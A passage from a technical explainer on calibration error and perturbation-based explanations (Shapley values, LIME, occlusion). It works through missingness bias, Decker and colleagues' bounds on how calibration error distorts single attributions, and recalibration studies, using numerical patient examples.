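A simulation by Wang and colleagues shows why they combine the frequency among a case's nearest neighbours with the network's own probability. They generated data with 100 features and known true probabilities, so they could measure the error for each case directly. Among cases with a true probability between 0.35 and 0.65, the frequency among the 50 nearest neighbours was off by 0.097 on average, and the network's probability by 0.107. Over all cases, the network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.094 compared with 0.106 for the neighbours. With 50 neighbours and a true probability of 0.5, chance alone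 produces an average error of 0.056, so neighbours are useful only where the network's error is fairly large.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real data, where Wang and colleagues report the ECE and the cross-entropy. They tested four recalibration methods on one tabular and three image datasets, and adding the local step often, but not always, lowered both measures. The cross-entropy is more informative here. It equals the average uncertainty of the outcomes, which is the same for every model, plus the average divergence between the true conditional probabilities and the predicted ones. A lower value on enough new data therefore shows that the predictions have moved closer to the true probabilities on average, but not how far away they still are or which of them have improved.

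The method's estimates also provably converge to the true probabilities as the data grow, provided that inputs with similar representations have similar probabilities. Wang and colleagues name this assumption as the method's main limitation. If a neighbourhood mixes cases with very different probabilities, the local frequency is biased, and the method should give it less weight.

### Inputs with few neighbours

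Barbera and colleagues describe a "proximity bias", reported in 2023, in which predictions are more likely to be poorly calibrated for inputs that have few similar inputs in the data. They argue that notions of calibration that ignore the distance between inputs cannot reveal this bias. A few unusual patients with a prediction of 0.7 have little effect on the frequency of the outcome among everyone with that prediction.

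Local methods work worst for these inputs. If the bandwidth gives a typical patient 100 effective neighbours but an unusual patient only five, the noise floor at p = 0.7 is 0.037 for the typical patient and about 0.17 for the unusual one. A larger bandwidth would include more neighbours for the unusual patient, but they would be less similar to her. Barbera and colleagues' network can move her closer to other patients in its new representation, but this helps only if their chance of illness is similar to hers. In Wang and colleagues' approach, a small w leaves her with roughly the number that the ordinary recalibration gave her.

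A high LCE for isolated inputs is also poor evidence of proximity bias, because even a perfect model would have one. A better test is to group all the inputs whose nearest neighbours are unusually far away and compare their average confidence with their accuracy. For 1,000 such patients with a prediction of 0.7, chance produces a gap of only about 0.012, so the test could detect a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the risk of unusual patients.

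## Why do explanations of single predictions depend on probabilities for altered inputs?

Software that explains predictions deliberately creates inputs that, like unusual patients, have few neighbours in the data. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of illness, and her doctor wants to know how much each entry in her record contributed. The model outputs only the probability, so a common approach is to change parts of the record, run the model on each changed version and compare the outputs. The explanation then depends on the model's predictions for records that don't belong to any real patient.

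Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 methods that work in this way, often known as perturbation-based explanations. (Other methods use gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes to the input.) Most of them follow the same steps:

1. Choose a subset S of the features to keep.
2. Replace all the other features, for instance with their averages.
3. Run the model on this perturbed input and record its output, f_S(x).
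4. Repeat with other subsets.
5. Combine the outputs into one attribution for each feature.

The output is usually the probability of one class, though some methods record the log-odds or the model's loss instead.

Suppose the patient's record has only two features. There are four subsets to try, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Only the first | 0.9 |
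| Only the second | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Only the last row is a prediction for the patient's actual record.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. To apply it to a prediction, we start with every feature replaced, restore the features one at a time and note how much the output changes at each step. If we restore the first feature and then the second, the output stays at 0.9, so both changes are zero. If we restore the second feature first, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and restoring the first feature then raises it back to 0.9. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of +0.1 for the first feature and −0.1 for the second.

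For d features, the formula is

φᵢ(x) = (1/d) Σ_S [f_{S∪{i}}(x) − f_S(x)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out feature i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the output with every feature replaced. In the example, both values are 0.9, so the attributions add up to zero. A feature that never changes the output gets an attribution of zero, and two features that always change it by the same amount get equal attributions. If the output is a sum of two parts, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the two parts. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

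Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's outputs for all 2^d subsets of d features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and an image divided into 196 patches has about 10^59. In practice, software runs the model on a random sample of subsets or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### LIME

LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a linear formula to the same kind of outputs. Each feature has a coefficient βᵢ, which counts only when the feature is kept. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

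Σ_S w(S) × (β₀ + Σ_{i∈S} βᵢ − f_S(x))²,

where w(S) is a weight for each subset, and uses β₁, β₂ and so on as the attributions. With equal weights, the two-feature example again gives +0.1 and −0.1. The user can also give more weight to inputs that are closer to the original. If the weight halves with each feature replaced, the attributions become +0.13 and −0.07.

An even simpler method, usually called occlusion, replaces one feature at a time and measures how far the output falls. It gives +0.2 for the first feature and zero for the second. The model and patient are the same for every method, so these differences come entirely from how the methods combine the four outputs.

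### Attributions as weighted sums

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show that all of these methods have the form

φ(x) = Aϑ(x).

Here ϑ(x) is the list of the 2^d outputs, and A is a table of weights with one row for each feature and one column for each subset. The weights depend on the method but not on the model or the patient. For Shapley values with two features, in the order of the table above,

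φ₁ = −½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9 − ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.1,

φ₂ = −½ × 0.9 − ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.9 = −0.1.

For LIME, let each row of a matrix Z describe one subset, with a 1 in the first column for the constant β₀, followed by a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each feature replaced. Let W be the diagonal matrix of the weights w(S). The usual solution for weighted least squares is

β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWϑ(x),

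which is also a weighted sum of the outputs. Dropping the row for β₀ leaves A. This fails if LIME adds the common penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, because the fit is then no longer linear in the outputs.

The actual prediction has little weight in the formula. With ten features, its weight in every Shapley value is 0.1, while the absolute weights of the 1,023 perturbed inputs add up to 1.9. In the two-feature example, both attributions would be zero if the model had predicted 0.9 instead of 0.7 for the record with only the second feature kept. The doctor's explanation therefore depends on whether that 0.7 is meaningful.

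### What to put in place of a feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so something has to take its place. Covert and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to do this. The simplest is to use a fixed value, such as black or grey for part of an image, or the average for an entry in a medical record. But a fixed value also gives the model information. A blood pressure of zero means the patient is dead, and a black square could be an object. Even averages can produce an unrealistic record if nobody is average in every respect.

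Blurring part of an image avoids hard edges but leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, so f_S(x) still depends on features that S is supposed to leave out.

Another approach is to fill the gaps with values from other cases, run the model on many such mixtures and average the outputs. If the values come from the whole population, the mixtures can still be impossible. Replacing the sex of a pregnant patient in this way would produce a pregnant man about half of the time. Sampling only from cases that match the features kept avoids this, and it gives

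f_S(x) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

where X_S stands for the features in S. If f(x) is the true conditional probability P(Y = 1 | x), then f_S(x) is P(Y = 1 | x_S), the chance of illness given only the entries that S keeps. A fixed value gives no such guarantee, even for a perfect model. But matching cases are scarce when S contains many features, for the same reason that small neighbourhoods contain few patients. Analysts then have to estimate the distribution of the missing values with another model, which brings its own errors.

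Lin and colleagues proved that, with this matched sampling, two models that agree on all realistic inputs receive the same attributions. With fixed values or sampling from the whole population, their attributions can be quite different, because the models may disagree about the unrealistic inputs. Other researchers had already used such disagreement to build models whose reliance on sensitive features did not show up in LIME or in SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values. Ordinary test data cannot reveal the problem, because two models that agree on every realistic input have the same accuracy and calibration error on those inputs.

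### Missingness bias

Replacing features can itself push a model towards certain classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called this effect missingness bias. As they blacked out more small square patches in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, more often predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It predicted crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling for a photograph of a flatworm, depending on which patches were black.

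The network's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, so losing evidence for the right answer probably explains only some of the changes. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares.

This affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the network with eight different replacement colours and compared the highest-ranked patches. Explanations of the same prediction agreed little more than random ones did. In another test, they blacked out the highest-ranked patches to see how soon the prediction changed. The LIME explanations for the network did no better than random rankings or explanations made for a different network. Black patches changed the predictions so easily that the test did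 not separate good explanations from bad ones.

A vision transformer handles an image as a list of patches, so the analyst can delete patches instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer kept most of its predictions even when large parts of the image were missing, and that its own LIME explanations now did best in the test. Its explanations were also the same for all eight colours, but this is no evidence that they were right, because deleting patches involves no colour. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out also made its predictions much more stable. However, retraining changes the model, so it cannot be used to explain the decisions of a model already in use.

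More recent work has found the same bias in medical models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested models for scans and tissue images, for medical exam questions and for tabular patient data. One image model correctly detected a brain tumour but answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class on perturbed and on ordinary inputs:

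bias = KL(class frequencies on perturbed inputs || class frequencies on ordinary inputs).

If a model chooses "tumour" for half of the ordinary scans but only 20% of the perturbed ones, the bias is 0.19. The size of the bias varied with the share of features replaced. Other replacement values helped only in some cases. Some models have a built-in way to handle missing values, but using it increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets. Temperature scaling also brought little improvement, which is unsurprising because it never changes which class the model ranks first.

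A model can do well on this measure and badly on calibration error, or the reverse. Suppose that 60% of patients are healthy and 40% have a tumour, and that a model identifies them correctly from ordinary scans. If the whole scan is blacked out, the best possible prediction is a 60% chance of "healthy" for every patient. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, but "healthy" is now always the top class, so the bias is 0.51. Suppose another model answered "healthy" to 60% of heavily blackened scans and "tumour" to the rest, always with 99% confidence and regardless of the patient's condition. Its bias would be zero, but its calibration error would be very large. Missingness bias is therefore most convincing as a fault when the altered scan still contains the evidence for the right class, as in the brain scan.

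### Calibration error on perturbed inputs

A perturbed input keeps the label of the original. A photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog" after half of it is blacked out, and a patient's outcome doesn't change when the software replaces her blood test result with an average. We can therefore define calibration for perturbed inputs in the usual way, and the calibration error under perturbation is that of f_S instead of f.

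This error can be large even when a model is calibrated on ordinary inputs, because the two errors are averages over different inputs. For example, if every feature is replaced by a fixed value, all patients have identical records and get the same prediction, which is calibrated only if it equals the overall rate of illness. In the two-feature example, the output with no features kept is 0.9, which would be calibrated if 90% of patients were ill. If half of them were ill, CE_KL would be 0.51.

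Decker and colleagues measured this error for a range of models. On tabular data, they tested a standard neural network and a ResNet adapted for tables on four datasets (Electricity, Covertype, Credit and Pol), and replaced features with averages. On ImageNet, they tested ResNet50, DenseNet121, a vision transformer (ViT) and SigLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. They replaced parts of each image with zeros in one set of tests and blurred them in another. They estimated CE_KL on at least 5,000 unseen samples from each dataset, using the method of Popordanoska and colleagues, which approaches the correct value as the sample grows. For each model, they report the average and maximum error across different shares of replaced features.

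On tabular data, the maximum ranged from 0.012, for the ResNet on Electricity, to 0.863, for the same type of network on Pol. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 70% of the time, always predicting 0.77 would give an error of about 0.013, and always predicting 0.99 would give 0.78. On images, the maximum ranged from 0.037 to 0.418:

| Model | Zeros | Zeros, after temperature scaling | Blur | Blur, after temperature scaling |
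|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.416 | 0.166 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.055 | 0.025 |

Blurring produced a much lower calibration error than replacing features with zeros for three of the four models, but made almost no difference for ResNet50. Blurring may have done better partly because it leaves some information in the image. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a replacement method has removed the features whose contribution is being measured.

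The maxima could also be smaller than the errors for particular subsets of features, because they compare shares of replaced features and many different subsets have the same share. If the model is overconfident when one half of the features is replaced and underconfident when the other half is, the two errors can cancel, as they do at the two clinics.

Ordinary temperature scaling, which fits one temperature on unperturbed data, is an unreliable remedy. It reduced the maximum error for three of the image models but raised it for the vision transformer, from 0.262 to 0.306 with zeros. On tabular data, it raised the maximum error in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. A likely reason is that some models are slightly underconfident on ordinary inputs but overconfident on perturbed ones. The best temperature for ordinary inputs is then below 1, which makes every prediction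 more extreme, including those for perturbed inputs. With two classes, for example, a temperature of 0.8 raises a probability of 0.8 to 0.85.

The error also depends on how much of the input the software replaces. Across ten tabular datasets, it tended to rise steadily with the share of replaced features for both types of network. Most of the image models followed the same pattern. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), a shorter paper by the same researchers, had already reported it for three of them. ResNet50 was an exception, because its error with zeros as replacements was largest when only a small part of the image was replaced.

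The explanation method determines which of these errors matter most. Shapley values give the same total weight to the changes in output at every stage, from restoring the first feature to restoring the last. Occlusion replaces only one feature at a time, and LIME can be set to favour lightly perturbed inputs. Used this way, both methods would rely on the outputs with the smallest calibration error for most of the models tested, but on some of those with the largest error for ResNet50.

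## How far can calibration error distort the explanation of one prediction?

Decker and colleagues measured calibration errors on perturbed inputs as averages over thousands of cases, but an attribution explains the prediction for one case. They therefore first ask how much a set of features helps the model on average across the whole population, and then turn to single predictions.

### How useful a set of features appears to be

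Let f_∅ be the model when the software replaces every feature, and f_S, as before, the model when it keeps those in S. Decker and colleagues take over a definition from earlier work by Covert, Lundberg and Lee. The predictive power of S is the amount by which keeping S lowers the average loss:

v(S) = E[loss of f_∅] − E[loss of f_S].

If the loss is cross-entropy, their Theorem 3.2 splits this into three parts:

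v(S) = KL(P(Y) || f_∅) + I(f_S(X), Y) − CE_KL(f_S).

The first part is the baseline bias, which compares how often the outcome occurs overall with the model's prediction when the entire input is replaced. I(f_S(X), Y) is the mutual information between the model's output and Y, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning that output. The last part is the calibration error when the model sees only S.

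The proof starts from the split of expected cross-entropy into calibration error and refinement error. If H(Y) is the uncertainty before any forecast, the refinement error is H(Y) − I(f_S(X), Y), so

E[loss of f_S] = H(Y) − I(f_S(X), Y) + CE_KL(f_S).

When the software replaces every feature with a fixed value, all cases get the same prediction. That prediction provides no information about Y, and its calibration error is KL(P(Y) || f_∅), so

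E[loss of f_∅] = H(Y) + KL(P(Y) || f_∅).

Subtracting one line from the other gives the theorem.

Like the Brier score, the expected loss splits into miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the outcome. Jochen Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every strictly proper score (one that a forecaster can optimise only by giving the true distribution) splits in this way. For cross-entropy, the discrimination term is the mutual information.

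The derivation needs f_∅ to be the same for everyone, which is not true of blurring, because a blurred image still depends on the original. In that case the predictive power is

v(S) = I(f_S(X), Y) − I(f_∅(X), Y) + CE_KL(f_∅) − CE_KL(f_S).

### An example with numbers

Suppose the two features in the earlier example are a blood test and a scan. Half of all patients have a positive blood test and, independently, half have a positive scan. The chance of illness is 10% if both are negative, 30% if only the scan is positive, 70% if only the blood test is positive and 90% if both are positive. The model predicts exactly these chances from complete records, so its predictions are right for every real patient.

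The software replaces a result with its average, which is halfway between negative and positive and appears in no real record. On records with replaced results, the model gives the outputs from the earlier table: 0.9 with both results replaced, 0.9 with only a positive blood test kept and 0.7 with only a positive scan kept. Suppose that its outputs for patients with negative results are correct, at 0.2 with only the blood test kept and 0.4 with only the scan kept. Theorem 3.2, with natural logarithms, then gives the following values.

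| Features kept | Baseline bias | Mutual information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the blood test | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Only the scan | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.74 |

The scan alone provides very little information, but its measured predictive power is 0.52, nearly all of which is baseline bias. When both results are replaced, the model gives every patient a 0.9 probability of being ill, although only half of them are. Its loss is then so high that any output closer to the truth looks like a large improvement.

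Calibration error can raise the measured predictive power as well as lower it. Decker and colleagues stress the lowering, which comes from the last term. The baseline bias, which is the calibration error on the completely replaced input, raises the measured power of every other subset. If an analyst divides the predictive power between the features with Shapley values, each feature gets an equal share of this bias. The blood test gets 0.45 and the scan 0.29, compared with 0.20 and 0.03 for a model that is calibrated on every perturbed input. The scan then looks almost two thirds as useful as the blood test, when it is only about an eighth as useful.

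If a model is calibrated on all the perturbed inputs, both error terms are zero and v(S) = I(f_S(X), Y). Covert, Lundberg and Lee had already shown this for a model that gives true conditional probabilities, and Decker and colleagues extend it to any calibrated model. But the formula measures the information in the model's output, which may be much less than the information in the features. For example, the model that gives 0.7 to everyone at the two clinics, whatever the software replaces, has a predictive power of zero for every S, even though knowing the clinic would reduce the uncertainty about illness by 0.10.

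### The same patient with calibrated outputs

Suppose one patient's blood test and scan are both positive. We can replace each of the model's outputs for this patient with the frequency of illness among patients who get the same output when the software keeps the same features.

| Features kept | Model's output | Frequency of illness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Only the blood test | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
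| Only the scan | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The model's own outputs give Shapley values of +0.1 for the blood test and −0.1 for the scan. With the frequencies, they are

blood test: ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.6) = +0.3,

scan: ½ × (0.6 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.8) = +0.1.

The prediction is 0.9 in both cases, but the scan's attribution changes sign. A doctor who saw the original explanation would conclude that the scan had counted against illness, even though a positive scan makes illness more likely.

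Both attributions are too low by 0.2, entirely because of the error in the output with no features kept. With d features, an error of e in that output shifts every Shapley value by −e/d, which here is −0.4/2 = −0.2. The two errors of 0.1 cancel. An equal shift in all attributions can change their signs but not their order.

Errors in other outputs can change the order too. Suppose all four outputs matched the frequencies except the one for the blood test alone, which was 0.5 instead of 0.8. The blood test would then get 0.15 and the scan 0.25. But if all four outputs were too high by 0.05, the attributions would be exactly right, because they depend only on differences between the outputs. A large calibration error on perturbed inputs is therefore a reason to distrust an explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

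Calibrating the outputs also changes occlusion's attributions, from 0.2 and 0 to 0.3 and 0.1, even though occlusion never uses the output with no features kept. In this example, the effects of the two tests are additive after calibration, so occlusion, LIME and Shapley values agree.

This kind of error would also distort an explanation of the brain scan from Sridhar and colleagues, in which blacking out irrelevant tissue changed the model's answer to "healthy". Suppose the probability of "tumour" fell from 0.9 to 0.2. An occlusion explanation that treated that tissue as one feature would give it an attribution of 0.7, although it contains no tumour.

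It is debatable whether the original attributions are mistakes. The model does give 0.9 to a record with both results replaced, and an engineer who wants to know how it handles such records needs that number. Decker and colleagues also want the changes in output used in an explanation to reflect actual changes in how likely the outcome is, which is what the doctor needs to know. Below, "distortion" means the difference from the attributions that calibrated outputs would give.

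### If every output is nearly right

If we know that no output for this patient is wrong by more than ε, we also know that each Shapley value is wrong by at most 2ε. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to rank and prune pieces of context, proves this bound. Because Shapley values are additive, the error in each one is the Shapley value of the output errors. This is a weighted average of differences between two output errors, and each difference is at most 2ε because each output error is at most ε in size.

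Sampling adds a further error. With M random orders of adding features, d features and a largest possible change B in the output, it is at most

B × √(2 ln(2d/δ) / M)

with probability 1 − δ. With ten features, 1,000 orders, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the extra error is at most 0.11. A hundred times as many orders reduce it to 0.011, but however many there are, the 2ε remains.

Lin and colleagues give two limits on the distortion of the whole list of attributions. If ϑ and ϑ* are the lists of original and calibrated outputs, then for Shapley values

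‖φ − φ*‖ ≤ 2√d × (largest error in any output),

‖φ − φ*‖ ≤ √(2/d) × ‖ϑ − ϑ*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. In the two-test example, the actual distortion is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. The formulas give 1.13 and 0.42. Which of them is closer depends on the case. If all 1,024 outputs for ten features had errors of size 0.1, they would give 0.63 and 1.43.

The first limit is the same for occlusion, but the factor in the second, which is √(2/d) for Shapley values, depends on the method. With ten features, it is 0.45 for Shapley values and 3.3 for occlusion, which relies on only 11 outputs. It is only 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all subsets with equal weights, but Banzhaf attributions don't add up to the change in the prediction. Lin and colleagues proved that Shapley values have the lowest possible factor among a family of methods whose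 attributions do add up to that change.

These limits help with a real patient only if we know how wrong the model's outputs are for her. Each output is a prediction about one perturbed record, so Zhao and colleagues' theorem applies to it as it does to the original prediction. We can measure the calibration error on perturbed inputs, but only as an average over patients.

### A bound that uses calibration error

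Decker and colleagues try to get from this average to a single explanation in their Theorem 3.4. Let φ(x) be the attributions for an input x, and let φ*(x) be those that the same method would give if the model were perfectly calibrated on every kind of perturbed input. Let CE_max be the largest value of CE_KL(f_S) for any subset S. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) × ‖φ(x) − φ*(x)‖² ≤ 2 × CE_max + √(8 log(1/δ)).

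The left-hand side is the squared distortion, averaged over the features. For the patient with two positive tests it is 0.04.

This reconstruction of the proof for Shapley values gives both terms on the right-hand side, though the published proof may differ. The calibrated output for x is defined as the frequency of the outcome among cases with the same output, as in the two-test example, and e_S(x) is the model's error relative to that frequency.

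1. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference between two probabilities is at most half of their Kullback-Leibler divergence. Averaged over all inputs, e_S(x)² is therefore at most CE_KL(f_S)/2, and so at most CE_max/2.
2. When the software restores feature i, the change in output is wrong by e_{S∪{i}}(x) − e_S(x). The square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squares, so the average square of this error is at most 2 × (CE_max/2 + CE_max/2) = 2 × CE_max.
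3. A Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the squared distortion is also at most 2 × CE_max on average.

This gives the first term of the theorem, but only as a bound on the average over all inputs. Something else has to cover the difference between one patient and the average, and the second term has exactly the form of Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values in a range of width R, their mean exceeds its expected value by more than

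R × √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at most δ. If the outputs are probabilities, every Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, so the squared distortion lies between 0 and 4. Setting R = 4 and n = 1 gives √(8 log(1/δ)).

### How much the bound rules out

Hoeffding's inequality is useful for the mean of many values, but here there is only one. At δ = 0.05, the second term of the bound is 4.90. The squared distortion can never exceed 4, so the theorem is true at that level but rules out no possible distortion, whatever the calibration error. The same is true for every δ below about 0.135, because the second term reaches 4 when log(1/δ) = 2. This follows from the theorem's statement and does not depend on Decker and colleagues' proof.

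A much simpler argument does better. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distortion is at most

2 × CE_max / δ.

We can compare the two formulas using ResNet50 with zeros as replacement values. Its largest published calibration error fell from 0.4177 to 0.0128 after Decker and colleagues recalibrated the network on perturbed images.

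| δ | Theorem 3.4, at 0.4177 | Markov, at 0.4177 | Theorem 3.4, at 0.0128 | Markov, at 0.0128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.73 | 16.7 | 4.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 3.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 3.19 | 1.67 | 2.38 | 0.05 |

A bound above 4 tells us nothing about the distortion. For the original network, neither formula limits the distortion for the worst fifth of the images. For the recalibrated network, Theorem 3.4 is still nearly useless, but Markov's inequality does limit the distortion, though only loosely. A squared distortion of 0.51 corresponds to a typical error of 0.72 per feature, while Shapley values for an image with many patches are often a few hundredths or less, since they add up to at most 1.

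Under Markov's inequality, CE_max would have to be about 0.00006, some 200 times smaller than 0.0128, to guarantee a typical error below 0.05 for 95% of inputs. A value that small would also be hard to verify, because chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model a measured error of about 0.001 when an analyst sorts 5,000 yes-or-no outcomes into ten bins.

Without further information, we cannot improve on Markov's inequality. The average distortion can be the same whether everyone has a small distortion or a few people have a large one, as with calibration itself. In either formula, the probability is over the random choice of an input, so a particular patient may still be one of the exceptions.

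The bound on the average is also loose. In the two-test example, CE_max is 0.51, which is the calibration error when both results are replaced, so the bound is 1.02. The squared distortion actually averages 0.041 over the four types of patient. Part of the gap comes from using the largest calibration error for every subset. If we instead use each subset's own error, weighted as in the Shapley value, the bound falls to 0.27.

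Theorem 3.4 makes more sense for a collection of explanations. For the average squared distortion of 1,000 independent explanations, Hoeffding's inequality would add only 0.15 at δ = 0.05, instead of the 4.90 it adds for a single explanation. The total for the recalibrated ResNet50 would be 0.18, which is well below 4 but again applies only to the group.

Both formulas also require the explained output to be a probability. Some software explains log-odds instead, which have no upper or lower limit, so a small calibration error can come with a very large distortion. For example, if a model gives 0.999 where the frequency is 0.99, the calibration error is 0.014 and the difference in probability is 0.009, but the difference in log-odds is 2.3.

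Decker and colleagues conclude from the theorem that calibrating a model on ordinary inputs is not enough to make its explanations reliable. This qualitative conclusion holds even though the bound is weak. In the two-test example, the model's predictions are right for every complete record, but one attribution still has the wrong sign.

### What pooled errors can hide

The theorem requires the largest calibration error of any single subset of features. Decker and colleagues instead draw random subsets within each level, such as 40% to 50% of the features replaced, and pool them, so the published maxima are only the largest errors across levels.

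Suppose one perturbation keeps only the left half of a scan and another keeps only the right half. Among patients with a predicted probability of 0.7 from the left half, 90% are ill. Among an equal number with the same prediction from the right half, 50% are ill. The calibration errors for the two groups are 0.12 and 0.09. An analysis by perturbation level combines the groups because both perturbations replace half of the image. In the combined group 70% are ill, so the measured error is zero.

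Because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is convex, the error of a mixture of subsets is at most the average of their separate errors, and so at most the largest of them. If we use a pooled maximum instead of CE_max in Theorem 3.4 or Markov's inequality, the result may therefore be too small. In the example with two half-scans, the result would be zero, although every output of 0.7 is off by 0.2. The figures of 0.51, 0.13 and 0.05 for the recalibrated ResNet50 are thus not guaranteed limits.

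Nobody could measure the true maximum for images. There are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ ways to replace half of an image's 196 patches. In a test with 5,000 images and a random subset for each, practically no subset would occur twice, so an analyst would have one outcome per subset, just as there is one outcome per patient in the original problem.

Testing every subset is more practical for tables with few columns. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and testing each on 5,000 records takes about five million model runs, which is feasible for a small model. For images, an analyst could choose 1,000 subsets in advance, measure the calibration error for each, and use only those subsets in every explanation. The largest of these estimates would tend to be too high because of sampling error, but it would at least apply to the perturbations that the explanation uses.

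### Wrong attributions at zero calibration error

Even if CE_max were zero, the attributions could be wrong for a particular patient, because the ideal explanation φ* uses the frequency of the outcome among everyone with the same output, and this group may contain very different people.

In the example of the two clinics, 90% of patients are ill at clinic A and 50% at clinic B. Each record now also contains the result of a swab, which is positive for half of the patients at each clinic. A patient with a positive swab has a 95% chance of illness at either clinic. With a negative swab, the chance is 85% at clinic A and 5% at clinic B. The model gives the correct chance when it has the complete record. When the software replaces the swab result, the model gives every patient 0.7, whatever the clinic. This is calibrated, because 70% of all patients are ill.

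For a patient at clinic A with a positive swab, occlusion gives the swab an attribution of 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25. But given her clinic, her chance of illness was already 0.9 before the swab result, so the result raised it by only 0.05. For a patient at clinic B with the same result, the attribution is also 0.25, although the result raised the chance of illness by 0.45.

Shapley values have the same problem. If the model outputs 0.95 when only a positive swab is kept and 0.7 when nothing is kept, the Shapley values for the patient at clinic A are 0.25 for the swab and 0 for the clinic. Those two outputs are also calibrated. But if the model output her clinic's own rate of 0.9 when only the clinic is kept, the values would be 0.15 for the swab and 0.10 for the clinic.

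In this example φ equals φ*, so the left-hand side of Theorem 3.4 is zero. Yet the swab's attribution under occlusion is wrong by 0.2 for every patient, which gives a mean squared error of 0.04. This error equals the grouping loss of the model without the swab, which is the variance of the true chances among patients who get the same output. The mean squared error of an occlusion attribution equals the grouping loss of the model without the feature whenever the full prediction is correct and the output without the feature is calibrated.

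The ideal explanation also depends on which patients we include in the population. For the patients at clinic A alone, the output of 0.7 has a calibration error of 0.12 instead of zero. The calibrated output becomes 0.9, and φ* for the swab drops from 0.25 to 0.05. The patient, her record and the model are the same in both calculations, so the reference class problem affects the explanation as well as the prediction.

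The figure of 0.25 correctly describes the model, which raises its output by that much when it receives the swab result. But the doctor needs to know how much the result changes this patient's chance of illness. For 0.25 to measure that, the output must be individually calibrated for perturbed records, meaning that it equals P(Y = 1 | x_S), the chance of illness given everything in the patient's record that the software has kept.

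*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits a model's expected loss into three parts: miscalibration, the information that the model loses when it reduces an input to a score, and the uncertainty that remains even given all the features. Recalibrating the score can reduce only the miscalibration. To recover lost information, such as the clinic in a record without a swab result, a developer has to change the model so that its output retains more of the input.

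## Does recalibrating on perturbed inputs give better explanations?

Recalibration can still bring a model's outputs on perturbed inputs closer to the observed frequencies. Several groups have tried to improve explanations by recalibrating models, starting with ordinary inputs.

### Calibrating on ordinary inputs

In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) recalibrated five image classifiers on unaltered photographs. They used temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which has more parameters and can change the predicted class. For one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.20 to 0.04.

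They then compared explanations before and after calibration, using 2,500 images from each dataset. In their deletion test, they blurred pixels in order, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell. A quick fall suggests that the highest-ranked pixels influenced the prediction. They measured each fall relative to the starting probability because calibrated networks start lower.

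Calibration helped most with Meaningful Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest region whose removal greatly lowers the probability. It helped somewhat with RISE, which averages the outputs for thousands of random masks, and made little difference to two gradient-based methods. For Meaningful Perturbation, the deletion test gave its best result at the temperature that calibrated the network. The method's explanations also became smoother and changed less when the image had a little noise added.

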